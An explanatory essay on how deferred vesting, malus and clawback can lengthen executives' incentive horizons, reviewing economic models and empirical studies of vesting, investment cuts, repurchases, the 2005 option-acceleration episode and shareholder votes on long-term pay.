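# Deferred Vesting, Malus and Clawback as Ways to Lengthen Executives' Incentive Horizons

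## Short incentive horizons and the three tools against them

Listed companies pay senior executives partly in shares and in options to buy shares, so that executives gain when the owners gain. This link lasts only while they hold the shares or options, and companies use deferred vesting, malus and clawback to extend it. Shares and options vest when they become the executive's to keep, sell or exercise. Under deferred vesting, the company awards the pay now and delivers it later, usually in yearly parts. Malus reduces or cancels deferred pay before it vests, and clawback reclaims pay the executive has already received. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, several jurisdictions brought in rules on bankers' pay. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka write in *Does the bonus cap work?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that the purpose of all three tools in the UK rules is to expose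 pay to losses that may take years to appear.

An executive's incentive horizon is how far into the future his own wealth depends on the company's results. A short horizon may encourage myopia, which means giving up long-run value to raise current profit or the current share price.

### How a cut can pay

A software company might plan to spend $10 million this year on better customer support. The spending is recorded as an ordinary expense, so it lowers this year's profit by $10 million, while the extra customer loyalty brings in revenue three or four years later. If the chief executive cancels the plan, this year's profit will be higher and the share price will probably rise too. Customers will leave later, when he may already have sold his shares.

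Suppose he will sell a fraction w of his shares now and keep the rest. The cut raises today's price by a and lowers the later price by b. Averaged over all his shares, he gains w·a and loses (1 − w)·b, so the cut pays him when

w·a > (1 − w)·b, or equivalently w > b/(a + b).

If a is $1 and b is $3, he cuts the project only when he will sell more than 75% of his shares now. Suppose he has 1,000 shares. If he sells 800 now, cutting gains him $800 and loses him $600 on the 200 he keeps, so he cuts. If he sells 700, he would gain $700 but lose $900 on the rest, so he leaves the project alone.

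The threshold falls as the damage shrinks. If the same cut costs only 25 cents a share later, he needs to be selling just over 20% of his shares. So this model implies many small sacrifices and few large ones.

The inequality depends only on the shares the chief executive is about to sell, not on the size of his whole holding. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) make this point in *Equity Vesting and Investment* to criticize the usual measures of executive incentives, which count everything he owns. Shares he means to keep for years may deter myopia.

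### Why investors do not put a stop to it

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, concluded that executives can gain from pumping up profits even when investors are rational. The economist Michael Jensen had taken roughly the opposite view in 1986, that investors who know executives pump up profits will discount those profits, leaving the executives nothing to gain. He attributed myopia to managers who own little stock or misunderstand what moves its price.

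In his model a company's profit has a lasting part and a passing part. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use this year's profit as a clue to later profits. The manager can raise this year's figure by borrowing from next year's at a bad rate: he sells an asset too early, or skips an investment that would have returned more than investors require. Investors cannot see how much he borrows. He will sell a fraction w of his shares at the market price and hold the rest. He keeps borrowing until one more dollar of profit today costs him, in next year's profit,

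(1 + r)/(1 − w) × (1 + w·k/r) dollars,

where r is the discount rate and k is the weight that investors give to this year's profit when they forecast later ones. If w is zero, the expression comes to 1 + r, which is what a long-term owner would want. Some invented numbers show how quickly it moves. With r at 10% and k at 0.2, a manager who will sell 10% of his shares gives up about $1.47 next year for a dollar now, so he turns down hidden investments that return less than 47%. If he will sell 20%, he gives up more than $1.90.

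Investors understand this, so they guess the right amount of borrowing and subtract it from reported profit. If a manager stops borrowing, investors still subtract that amount, mistake his true profit for an inflated one, and mark down his shares. The $1 in the simple example is therefore better understood as a fall in price that he avoids by cutting than as a windfall. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma because everyone would be better off with honest accounts and trusting investors, but that trust would give the manager a reason to inflate the accounts.

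This makes myopia hard to find in company accounts. The investments most at risk are those that outsiders cannot tell apart from running costs, such as extra attention to clients or low prices meant to win market share. A new factory is visible and so fairly safe. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce investments, but this is weak evidence for Jensen's conclusion that managers have no reason to underinvest. If managers approve only projects that clear an inflated hurdle, an announced project is very good news. The pressure should also vary between companies. Current profit is a poor guide to the future of a young biotechnology firm, so k is close to zero there, while managers of a mature business have more to fear from one bad quarter.

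A manager may feel pressure to raise current profit even without wanting to sell any shares. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein 1988) attributes this pressure to the threat of a takeover. Temporarily low earnings can leave the shares underpriced, which would let a raider buy the company cheaply, so the manager props up current profit to prevent it. The 1989 model also covers this case if w stands for the probability of a bid. A vesting schedule has no obvious effect on that probability, so even if Stein is right, deferral is probably only a partial remedy.

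### What executives admit to

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance chiefs about this directly. They e-mailed a questionnaire to 3,174 financial executives and left paper copies at a New York conference in November 2003. About 10% of the people they approached replied, representing 401 companies. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives at length.

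Graham and his co-authors asked executives how much value their company would give up to avoid a bumpy earnings path. Of the executives at public companies, 52% answered a small amount, 24% a moderate amount, 2% a large amount and 22% none. The combined 78% who would give up some value is the survey's best-known figure, but later writers often attach it to the wrong question. Edmans and colleagues, for instance, cite it as the share of executives who would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets.

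In separate questions about earnings targets, 79.9% of respondents agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, if a quarter looked likely to fall short. Some of that spending may be worth cutting, so the 55.3% who would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value are clearer evidence of short horizons.

Graham and colleagues also described a project that returns 16% to a company whose capital costs 12%, and asked how likely the company was to go ahead. The average answer was 80% if the company would still hit the analysts' forecast, and 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share. The answer fell to 52% if the company was going to miss by a wide margin anyway. This surprised the researchers, because a company with no hope of reaching its target has little reason to pass up a good project to protect it.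 The result is less surprising on Stein's account, in which every extra dollar of profit supports the share price, whether or not the company meets the forecast.

The answers also fit the model in that small sacrifices were common and large ones rare. The motives fit only in part. About 82% said that meeting benchmarks helps to maintain or raise the share price, but 77% also cited the management team's reputation, and one executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." An executive who fears for his job will cut the project however slowly his shares vest. Only 40% agreed that employees' bonuses were a factor, and 30% disagreed, though the researchers concede that executives may find it easier to admit to caring about the share price than about a bonus. The questions were also hypothetical, and only about a tenth of those surveyed chose to reply.

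Nobody has shown that the total damage is large. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, call the debate unsettled and describe the existing estimate of long-run losses as economically modest. They also have evidence that some research cuts give investors useful information. In 2003 regulators exposed illegal trading at several US mutual fund families, savers pulled their money out, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had done nothing wrong. Companies with more of their stock held by those funds became more likely to cut research to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts. Among the more exposed companies, those that did so earned higher returns over the next three years than comparable firms. Their explanation is that a healthy company with a wrongly depressed share price can withstand the cut, while an unhealthy one cannot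 easily copy it. The company still invests less than it should. But a drop in research spending does not by itself prove that an executive has harmed the owners, and it might even help them if he had been overspending.

### One award from grant to the end of clawback

Edmans and colleagues note that most share grants take three to five years to vest fully. The table uses a hypothetical grant of 3,000 shares that vests in three yearly parts, with a contract that lets the company reclaim each part for three years after it vests. The last column shows what the company could take if it discovered a problem just after the event in that row.

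| Time | Event | Still within the company's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The board awards 3,000 shares | 3,000 by malus |
| Year 1 | The first 1,000 vest, and he may sell them | 2,000 by malus, 1,000 by clawback |
| Year 2 | The next 1,000 vest | 1,000 by malus, 2,000 by clawback |
| Year 3 | The last 1,000 vest | 3,000 by clawback |
| Year 4 | Clawback ends for the first part | 2,000 by clawback |
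| Year 5 | Clawback ends for the second part | 1,000 by clawback |
| Year 6 | Clawback ends for the last part | Nothing |

Malus is easier to carry out than clawback because the company only has to withhold shares it has not yet delivered. Under clawback, it has to recover money from someone who may have sold the shares and spent the proceeds.

### What each tool changes

Deferral lowers w. The executive in the earlier example has 1,000 shares, 800 of them for sale. If 500 of those 800 have not yet vested, he can sell at most 300, and w drops to 0.3. He now gains $300 from the cut and loses $2,100 on the shares he still holds. That loss depends on the damage reaching the share price before the rest vest. If the customers take five years to leave and the shares vest in three, he can wait and sell before the price falls. The temptation also returns on each vesting date, and Edmans and colleagues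 found slower growth in investment in the quarters when more of a chief executive's equity vested.

Malus and clawback leave w alone and make the payment depend on what the company learns later. Let p be the probability that it discovers the harm in time and acts, and let F be the amount he then forfeits, averaged over all his shares. The cut now pays only when

w·a > (1 − w)·b + p·F.

The executive who sold 800 of his 1,000 shares gained $200, or 20 cents for each of the 1,000. If the shares trade at $50 and he would have to return the proceeds of all 800, F is $40 a share, and a 0.5% chance of having to return them is enough to cancel his gain.

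However powerful clawback looks on paper, p is close to zero for a cut of this kind, and the inequality goes back to what it was. A company can reclaim the money only if some event entitles it to, and cancelling a support programme produces no such event. Nobody has broken a rule or misstated a figure, and the customers who leave four years later may have left for other reasons. Unvested shares expose the executive to anything that moves the price, including damage that no one ever traces to him, whereas clawback lengthens his incentive horizon only for the events that the contract or the law names.

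### Underinvestment is not the same fault as hidden risk

So the tools address two faults. One is underinvestment, the fault in Stein's models and in most of the survey answers. The other is hidden risk or misreporting, as when a banker makes loans that earn well until the borrowers default, or a finance chief books sales that never took place. Malus and clawback suit this second fault because a later event exposes it, either a large loss or a restatement (a company's correction of financial statements it has already published).

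In banking, an executive's risky bets may harm taxpayers rather than shareholders. Harris and colleagues set out the argument that a bank which expects a government rescue has reason to reward such bets and not to penalise failure, because taxpayers carry part of the loss. The executive may then be doing what his shareholders want. Paying him in shares that vest slowly ties him more closely to those shareholders, so it is a doubtful cure for this problem.

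Evidence that a tool reduces either misreporting or underinvestment therefore does not show that it reduces the other, and pressure against one may even increase the other. Only 7.9% of the surveyed executives said that their company might alter accounting assumptions to reach a target, a tenth of the share who might cut spending. The survey came soon after the fraud at Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on financial reporting. Rajgopal told Duke's Fuqua School of Business, in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, that companies had grown wary of even legal accounting adjustments and apparently preferred to put off maintenance and profitable projects. Executives may also have been more willing to admit to cutting spending than to altering accounting assumptions. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) judged in *Value Destruction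 and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of those years did. If executives do respond to pressure against misreporting by cutting investment instead, a clawback rule could reduce misreporting and increase underinvestment at the same time, and a researcher who counted only restatements would record a success.

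## Investment in the quarters when CEO equity vests

Testing for underinvestment requires a measure of w, the fraction of his shares that a chief executive (CEO) is about to sell. Companies do not publish this, and the CEO may not have told anyone, so Edmans and colleagues instead used the value of the shares and options due to vest in each quarter. They found that investment slowed around vesting, but it is less clear whether this cost shareholders anything.

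### Measuring what a CEO is about to sell

A CEO's total equity holdings are a poor measure of how much weight he puts on the short-term stock price if he plans to keep most of them. In June 2008 James McCann, then chief executive of the flower retailer 1-800-Flowers.com, had vested shares and options worth about $236 million, but only about $371,000 more vested over the next fiscal year.

Actual share sales, which look like a more direct measure than vesting, can coincide with investment cuts without influencing them, because a CEO who privately expects bad news may do both. Other sales meet a sudden need for cash, and a sale the CEO did not foresee cannot have affected his earlier investment decisions. Edmans and colleagues found an association close to zero between investment growth and actual sales, which they attributed mainly to these unplanned sales.

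Gopalan, Milbourn, Song and Thakor (2014) proposed another measure, pay duration, in *Duration of Executive Compensation*. It is the average time until the parts of a pay package vest, weighted by their value:

D = (V₁t₁ + V₂t₂ + … + Vₙtₙ) / (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ),

where V is the value of each part and t the number of years until it vests. Salary and cash bonus count as parts with t equal to zero. Suppose a CEO receives $1.5 million in salary and bonus, $3 million in shares that vest in three equal yearly parts, and $1.5 million in options that all vest after four years. In millions of dollars, the calculation is

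D = (1.5×0 + 1×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 + 1.5×4) / 6 = 12/6 = 2 years.

Suppose the board sees a promising research programme ahead and adds $2 million in shares that vest after four years. Duration rises to 20/8, or 2.5 years, and research spending rises too, because the programme is promising. The two would rise together even if the CEO would have spent the same amount under any contract. Gopalan and his co-authors found longer durations at companies that spend more on research and development (R&D). Long-dated pay may encourage research, or research-heavy companies may choose long-dated pay, and duration alone can't show which. Because duration is an average, it also doesn't show how much vests on each date. A $6 million package that vests all at once after two years has the same duration as the first package above, but its holder faces one very large vesting date.

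Equity that vests in a given quarter mostly comes from grants the board made several years earlier, so that quarter's research prospects are unlikely to have determined how much vests. The CEO knows the vesting date in advance and can plan around it. He has reason to sell when the shares vest, because too much of his wealth is probably in one company and vesting usually brings a tax bill. Many companies also require executives to hold a minimum amount of vested stock, so new vesting lets him sell some without dropping below the minimum.

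CEOs sell more equity in quarters when more of it vests, but the relationship is weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity (about $2.3 million) goes with $140,000 more in sales that quarter, 16% of the average. That is only about six cents for each extra dollar that vests. The average CEO in the sample already had $70 million of vested equity, and the median had $13 million, so many of them could probably have sold much more at any time. Vesting equity is therefore a noisy measure of w, but it has the advantage that the noise has little to do with the company's current prospects.

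### How much investment slowed

Since 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to disclose executives' share and option awards grant by grant. Edmans and colleagues took these records from Equilar, a pay-data firm, and matched them to quarterly accounts. After they excluded financial companies and utilities, their sample covered 26,724 quarters at 2,043 companies over fiscal years 2007 to 2010.

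Equilar gives only yearly totals for vesting, so the researchers had to work out the quarter. Options vest on the anniversary of the grant, which the researchers inferred from the expiry date. For shares with no recorded grant date, they divided the total evenly among the company's known grant dates. For McCann, this gives $301,000 vesting in the second fiscal quarter, $70,000 in the fourth and nothing in the other two. Across the sample, nothing vested in 62% of quarters.

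They then related the change in investment from one quarter to the next, as a share of total assets, to the value of the equity vesting in that quarter. Their regression includes firm, year and quarter fixed effects, which adjust for everything that stays constant within a group. The firm effects compare each company with itself at other times. The year effects remove shocks that hit all companies, such as the financial crisis, and the quarter effects remove shared seasonal patterns. The researchers also controlled for the CEO's other equity, salary, bonus, age and tenure, and for the company's size, age, cash, debt, profitability, recent share returns and market value relative to assets.

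A one standard deviation rise in vesting equity was associated with a fall in the growth of R&D plus net capital expenditure equal to 0.2% of total assets at an annual rate, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. For a company with the sample's median assets of $856 million, that is $1.8 million a year, or about $450,000 in the quarter. Growth in the four other measures of investment tested also fell, including R&D alone and capital spending alone.

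The result is weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. All five estimates for the level were negative, but only one was significant at 5%. Edmans and colleagues suggest that a CEO can slow investment more easily than he can cut it, for example by putting off hiring new researchers instead of laying off current ones. This fits the threshold model.

Some grants vest only when the company reaches a profit target, so investment cuts could cause vesting, rather than the reverse, by raising profit. The association remained when the researchers kept only grants that vest with time. It also held for options alone, almost none of which carry performance conditions in the data.

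### Good news before the sale

A company announces its profit for a quarter after the quarter ends. A CEO who cuts investment to raise that profit and sells his shares within the quarter therefore gains from the cut only if investors learn of the higher profit before he sells.

Edmans and colleagues found that analysts raised their profit forecasts by more in quarters when more CEO equity vested. Companies also issued more positive earnings guidance (public statements about expected profit) in those quarters, while negative guidance did not change. Positive guidance rose by about 0.04 announcements a quarter for each standard deviation increase in vesting equity, though for strictly positive guidance the rise was significant only at the 10% level. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5%, relative to the market, in the three days around a positive announcement.

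CEOs tended to sell soon after positive guidance. In vesting quarters with positive guidance and some selling, 56% of the quarter's sales fell between the day of the guidance and the fifteenth trading day after it, compared with 33% if they had spread their sales evenly. This is partly because many companies bar executives from trading until they have announced earnings, and most guidance comes out with the earnings. Even so, the CEO benefits, although not by much. The average sale in the twenty trading days after positive guidance was about $958,000, so a 2.5% rise in the share price adds roughly $24,000. The researchers reply that people have traded illegally on inside information for similar sums, and that guidance is only one way to release news.

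The evidence on narrow earnings beats is the weakest of the three. A CEO who wants a high share price now and no embarrassment later has reason to raise forecasts to just below the profit he is about to report. Edmans and colleagues report that vesting equity made profit more likely to match the forecast or beat it by no more than a cent a share, and had no significant effect on larger beats. But the estimate for narrow beats is significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for larger beats is nearly as large before conversion into probabilities, so the evidence that the two effects differ is weak. The size of the effect on narrow beats is also unclear. The paper's text gives a rise of four percentage points on a base of 11.1%, but multiplying the marginal effect in the regression table by the standard deviation of vesting equity gives less than half a percentage point.

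### Myopia, efficient cuts or convenient timing

Edmans and colleagues consider three explanations for the slower investment. The first is myopia. The CEO may give up good projects to raise the price at which he sells his shares. The second is efficiency. CEOs may tend to spend too much, and concern for the share price may make them drop projects that were not worth doing. The third is timing. The board may have arranged for equity to vest when good projects are scarce anyway. Pay changes the CEO's behaviour under the first two explanations, but it harms shareholders only under the first.

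The simple timing explanation, that boards schedule equity to vest in quarters when good projects will be scarce, looks unlikely because boards would have to predict those quarters several years ahead. The association remained even after excluding every grant less than two years old. Analysts also revise their forecasts during the quarter. If the board could foresee the decline years before, analysts should have known about it by the start of the quarter and had no reason to revise. The association is clearest in older and larger companies, where careful timing would be less useful because they probably have fewer good projects to protect.

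The possibility that the cuts were efficient is much harder to rule out, because accounts record how much a company invests but not whether the money was well spent. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs that CEOs were running their companies more efficiently, but found no change in sales growth or in the cost of goods and operating expenses relative to sales. They rightly call this evidence "far from definitive", since a CEO could be careful about the price of raw materials and still waste money on research.

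Comparisons between companies tend to support myopia as the explanation. At companies with below-median ownership by institutions such as pension and mutual funds, the estimated effect on investment was about six times as large as at other companies, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Large investors have more reason to study a company's long-run value, so a CEO has less to gain from fooling them with one quarter's profit. Investment also slowed more under older CEOs, who have less of a career left to damage, but this difference was statistically significant for only one of the two combined measures of investment.

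Much of the lost investment seems to come back. R&D growth was still depressed in the quarter after vesting and recovered only in the third quarter after it. For R&D and net capital expenditure together, adding up the point estimates suggests that spending recovers about four fifths of the drop within three quarters, though the estimates are imprecise and come from separate regressions. Still, the rebound supports myopia over efficiency as the explanation for the cuts, because a CEO has reason to restart a good project that was put off but not a wasteful one that was dropped. It also makes the myopia look less harmful, because a company loses far less by starting a project six months late than by never starting it. The delay would matter most in a fast-moving industry.

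The researchers conclude that they cannot rule out that the cuts in investment are efficient. They add that a contract can cause some underinvestment and still be the best one available, since executives who must wait longer for their shares bear more risk and will want more pay in return. Among other things, they suggest that boards spread vesting evenly over the four quarters, so that less equity vests on any one date.

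### Repurchases and acquisitions

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, studied decisions whose results are easier to judge than those of investment cuts, such as share repurchases, in which a company buys back its own stock. A company's later share returns cannot show whether an investment cut was wise, because too many other decisions affect them and a cut has no announcement date.

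Suppose a company has 100 shares that are really worth $40 each, and it buys back ten of them at $50. It pays $500 for stock worth $400, so the holders of the other 90 shares lose about $1.11 per share. When the market price later drops to the true value, the poor return reveals the overpayment, even if the repurchase did not cause the drop. If the shares had been underpriced, the remaining holders would have gained from the repurchase, and the price would have risen as it moved to the true value.

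Acquisitions have an announcement date, and they are large enough to account for much of the later movement in the share price. The researchers illustrate the danger with Bazaarvoice, which bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. The share price climbed above $20, and officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the Department of Justice brought an antitrust suit, which forced Bazaarvoice to give up the business, and the price fell below $7. The case is not evidence that a vesting date prompted the deal.

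The main evidence is monthly and covers 2006 to 2015. In months when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, companies were 1.2 percentage points more likely to buy back shares, from a base of 24.5%, and 0.2 points more likely to announce an acquisition, from a base of 5.7%. The increase in acquisitions came from those paid for in cash, which investors tend to welcome more than those paid for in shares.

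The same rise in vesting equity was associated with lower returns after repurchases and acquisitions. After repurchases, returns relative to the market were 0.44 percentage points lower in each of the first two years and 0.19 points lower in the third. After acquisitions, they were 0.25 points lower in the first year and 0.24 points lower in the second. Measured against companies in the same industry or with similar characteristics, the shortfall persisted for four years. Companies with more vesting equity also later wrote down more goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays above the fair value of the target's identifiable assets. A write-down suggests that the buyer paid too much.

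These numbers are small, and they concern acquisitions rather than R&D cuts. They are still evidence against the efficiency reading, because if concern for the share price mainly restrained CEOs who spend too much, CEOs should make fewer acquisitions, or at least better ones, when more of their equity vests. The later returns do not show whether the postponed research was worth doing, since a CEO could overpay for a competitor and drop a useless laboratory project in the same quarter.

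### The earnings calendar

In *Equity-based compensation and the timing of share repurchases*, Dittmann, Li and colleagues (2025) seriously challenge the repurchase evidence. They argue that vesting and repurchases fall in the same months because both follow the company's schedule of earnings announcements.

Many companies stop trading in their own shares in the weeks before they announce earnings, when they hold information that investors lack. They usually announce early in the second month of a fiscal quarter and then start buying again, so the volume of repurchases is 42% higher in the second month than in the first. Boards tend to grant equity to the CEO within ten days after an announcement. The grants vest on anniversaries of the grant date, so they also vest in announcement months. Vesting and repurchases would therefore coincide even if CEOs ignored their own shares when deciding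 on repurchases.

Dittmann and colleagues studied 2,377 companies from 2006 to 2019 and found the same positive correlation between vesting and repurchases as earlier researchers. The correlation disappeared once they controlled for the month of the fiscal year and the share of days on which trading was restricted. Because a CEO might influence when his company announces earnings, these controls could remove part of the effect they were testing for. They therefore repeated the tests with the restricted days from three years earlier, and the findings held. Companies were also less likely to buy back shares in months when the CEO sold shares.

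Dittmann and colleagues also found the opposite for returns, with positive abnormal returns after repurchases that coincided with vesting or with CEO sales. Both sets of findings could be true if such repurchases beat the market but by less than they would have with less equity vesting. That explanation is harder to reconcile with their finding that when the CEO sold shares in the first year of a repurchase programme, the company's stock did better over the next four years than after the average programme. They also note that Moore (2023), who did find a link between expected CEO sales and repurchases, found no harm to long-run value.

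The calendar may not fully explain why repurchases coincide with vesting. In an earlier draft of the repurchase and acquisition paper, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019) counted vesting and repurchases by quarter. Companies announce earnings every quarter, so quarterly counts should remove most of any monthly pattern, yet repurchases were still more likely in quarters with more vesting. Dittmann and colleagues also did not study acquisitions, so their challenge does not extend to the later evidence on them. But the claim that vesting leads CEOs to make harmful repurchases is now in real doubt.

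Dittmann and colleagues do not test investment cuts either, and their argument applies less to the investment study because it uses quarterly figures. The study's results could still reflect seasonal patterns, however. Because grants vest on anniversaries, a company's equity tends to vest in the same quarter every year. If the company also tends to invest less in that quarter, vesting and weak investment will repeatedly coincide, with a rebound two or three quarters later. The study's quarter effects remove only seasonal patterns that all companies share, and none of its robustness tests allows each company a pattern of its own. Dropping recent grants does not solve this, because older grants also vest on anniversaries. The rise in analysts' forecasts is harder to explain this way, since analysts should know a company's seasonal patterns. Stronger evidence would come from changes in vesting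 dates unrelated to the company's own calendar, such as the accelerated option vesting that an accounting reform prompted at some companies in 2005.

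## Two natural experiments on shorter and longer incentive horizons

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions at some companies but not at similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how the companies are run. Researchers can then compare the two groups almost as if companies had been assigned to them at random. The accounting reform of 2005 comes close to this. It led hundreds of companies to drop the vesting periods on options they had already granted, which abruptly shortened their CEOs' incentive horizons. Close shareholder votes on long-term pay let researchers study longer horizons, because a few percentage points decided whether a company came under pressure to lengthen its executives' horizons.

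### How an accounting rule removed vesting periods

For decades US companies could give executives options without recording a cost. Under a 1972 rule, companies recorded as an expense only the amount by which the share price exceeded the exercise price (the price at which the holder may buy the share) on the grant date, so those that set the two prices equal recorded nothing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, tried to change this in the early 1990s. It backed down after more than 4,000 Silicon Valley employees rallied against the plan and the Senate passed a resolution opposing it. In December 2004, after a run of corporate scandals, the board adopted FAS 123-R, which made companies deduct the fair value of options from profit.

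The rule also covered options from earlier years that had not vested by the time the company had to comply. But a company could avoid much of the charge by letting those options vest before its deadline. It recorded no charge if the exercise price was above the current share price, and otherwise recorded only the difference between the two. For an option with a fair value of $7 and an exercise price of $20, at a company whose shares trade at $21, early vesting takes $1 off reported profit instead of $7. The average saving was 23% of net income.

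Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, counted 723 companies that accelerated vesting in this way. They measured CEOs' incentives from unvested equity as the amount that a CEO's unvested shares and options gain or lose when the share price moves by 1%. Acceleration cut these incentives by 78%, the largest drop at those companies in ten years. The CEO could now exercise his options and sell the shares whenever he liked, so acceleration raised w, the fraction he could sell early, without changing how much equity he had.

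### Deadlines that depended on the fiscal year

In a working paper with the same title, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found no difference in investment when they simply compared companies that accelerated vesting with companies that did not. They suspected that growth was hiding the effect. Fast-growing companies rely heavily on options, so they had more reason to accelerate, and they also tend to invest more.

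The compliance deadline allowed a better comparison because it depended on when a company's fiscal year ended. In April 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission ruled that each company had to comply from its first fiscal year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended on 30 June had to comply in July 2005, while one whose year ended on 31 May had until June 2006. Companies whose years ended between June and December had early deadlines, the last of them on 1 January 2006. Most companies had chosen their year-ends long before, so the choice is unlikely to have reflected their investment plans for 2005.

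That year 10.7% of the companies with an early deadline accelerated vesting, against 6% of those with a late one. The early deadline therefore seems to have led about 4.7% of the companies facing it to accelerate. Suppose, as an invented example, that early-deadline companies invested 0.2% of assets less than the others on average. If the deadline affected investment only through vesting, that 4.7% of companies must account for the whole gap, so they must have cut investment by an average of 0.2/0.047, or about 4.3% of assets. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. The published study also uses 2006, when late-deadline companies were more likely to accelerate.

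This design deals fairly well with the calendar problem in the quarterly vesting study by Edmans and colleagues. The deadline came only once, while a company's seasonal habits repeat every year, and the 2014 draft found no similar gap in investment in the years before the rule.

### What the CEOs did with the freedom to sell

CEOs at companies that accelerated option vesting cut both capital spending and R&D. Ladika and Sautner estimate the cut at $14 million for the median such company, and CEOs whose horizons shortened more made bigger cuts. In a later summary for investors, Ladika and Sautner wrote that these companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and that their share prices rose in the short term. Over the next year, their CEOs exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares. This is consistent with CEOs cutting spending to sell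 at a better price.

The size of the cut is much less certain than its direction. In *Do top executives behave myopically?*, Sautner (2016) explains that the $14 million cut corresponds to a one-standard-deviation rise in the percentage of options accelerated and equals 41% of average investment before the rule. Edmans and colleagues found 11% for a standard deviation of vesting equity. A company that releases several years of options at once should see a larger effect, but 41% is still large. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. The 2014 draft reported a $3 million cut in capital spending alone and a sixfold rise in option exercises. The rise in exercises was threefold by 2016 and is 65% in the published version.

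The draft's coefficient implies that a company accelerating an extra 1% of its outstanding options cuts capital spending by 0.28% of assets. The average accelerating company released 26.5% of its outstanding options that year, so its implied cut is about 7.5% of assets. That is oddly large, since the standard deviation of capital spending in the sample, relative to industry averages, was only 5.1%. The $3 million figure looks modest because it describes a rise of only two percentage points in the options accelerated. Either the companies that accelerated options because of the deadline were unusually sensitive to doing so, or the early deadline also depressed investment in some other way.

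### What else the deadline could have done

One concern is that the accounting charge itself reduced investment. About nine in ten early-deadline companies did not accelerate vesting, so in general they had to start deducting the cost of unvested options from profit when their deadline came. For companies with fiscal years ending between June and November, that happened during 2005. Most companies follow the calendar year and started on 1 January 2006, so the charge could have affected their 2005 investment only if CEOs acted in anticipation. Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets*, used the same staggered deadlines and found that companies which recorded the expense reported much slower earnings growth. Analysts and investors marked these companies down even though their underlying profitability had not changed. A CEO who faced or expected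 such a markdown might postpone a project to support reported profit, even if none of his options had vested early. Such a delay would still be myopic, but early vesting would not have caused it.

Because the method attributes the whole gap between the two groups to a small number of swayed companies, it magnifies any effect of the accounting charge about twentyfold. If the charge caused a difference of 0.1% of assets, it would look like a cut of about 2% of assets caused by early vesting. CEOs with a larger loss of unvested incentives made larger cuts, which suggests that vesting was the cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because those CEOs probably worked at companies that used options heavily, and even a company that accelerated its old options had to deduct the cost of new ones.

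Early vesting also meant that CEOs forfeited less pay when they left. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) reports that CEOs could keep 33% more of their options on departure, and that their voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21%. A CEO who plans to leave has little reason to start a project that his successor will finish, whether or not he wants to raise the share price. Companies also accelerated options for employees at all levels, so if engineers left too, research spending could have fallen without anyone deciding to cut it. These are real drawbacks of removing vesting periods, but they are different from the one in Stein's model, and a longer vesting schedule might reduce them even if share prices played no part.

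There is some evidence that the cuts were harmful. In the 2014 draft, they appeared only in industries with little competition and were concentrated at companies that few analysts followed, where a CEO could more easily get away with them. Risk-adjusted returns at companies that accelerated vesting also trailed the stock market by about 14% over the following two years. But that figure covers every company that chose to accelerate, including those that would have done so under any deadline. A board willing to drop its CEO's vesting schedule to improve reported profit may have made other short-sighted decisions that hurt returns.

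### How a narrow vote can stand in for a lottery

Regression discontinuity is a method for estimating the effect of something that a rule assigns at a sharp cut-off. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 50 in an exam. Scholarship holders will probably earn more later, but this could be because they were better students to begin with. Applicants who scored 49 and 50 are nearly identical, and a lucky guess may have separated them. If earnings rise smoothly with the exam score and then jump at 50, the scholarship is the likely cause of the jump. The method fails if something else changes at 50, or if applicants can manipulate their scores to reach it.

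Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, applied this to shareholder votes. They collected 808 proposals on long-term executive pay that came to a vote at US companies between 1997 and 2012. The proposals asked for restricted shares, restricted options or incentive plans that pay out over several years. At the telecommunications company Lucent, for instance, such a proposal passed in February 2005 with 50.1% of the vote. The estimate comes from the equation

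y = β × Pass + P(v) + e,

where y is the outcome, such as the share return on the day of the vote, Pass is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed, and v is the share of votes in favour. P is a smooth curve that may take a different shape on each side of the threshold, and e covers everything else. The number of interest is β, the height of the jump at the threshold, which is 50% at most companies.

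Companies where proposals passed were, for example, smaller than the rest and had more of their shares owned by institutions. Flammer and Bansal found no significant differences between companies where proposals narrowly passed and those where they narrowly failed. They also found no bunching of votes just above or below the threshold, which would have suggested manipulation.

### Share prices rose at once and profits later

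A proposal that barely passed raised the share price by 1.14% on the day of the vote, compared with one that barely failed. At the sample's median market value of $14.2 billion, that is about $160 million. The table shows the other effects, which compare both groups with their position before the vote. Its first four rows are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Year of the vote | Next year | Average of years two to four |
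|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −0.29 | +0.42 | +0.94 |
| Profit margin | −0.15 | +0.77 | +1.91 |
| Sales growth | −1.54 | +1.49 | +3.85 |
| R&D as a share of assets | +0.36 | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Social rating (number of strengths) | +0.29 | +0.59 | +0.63 |

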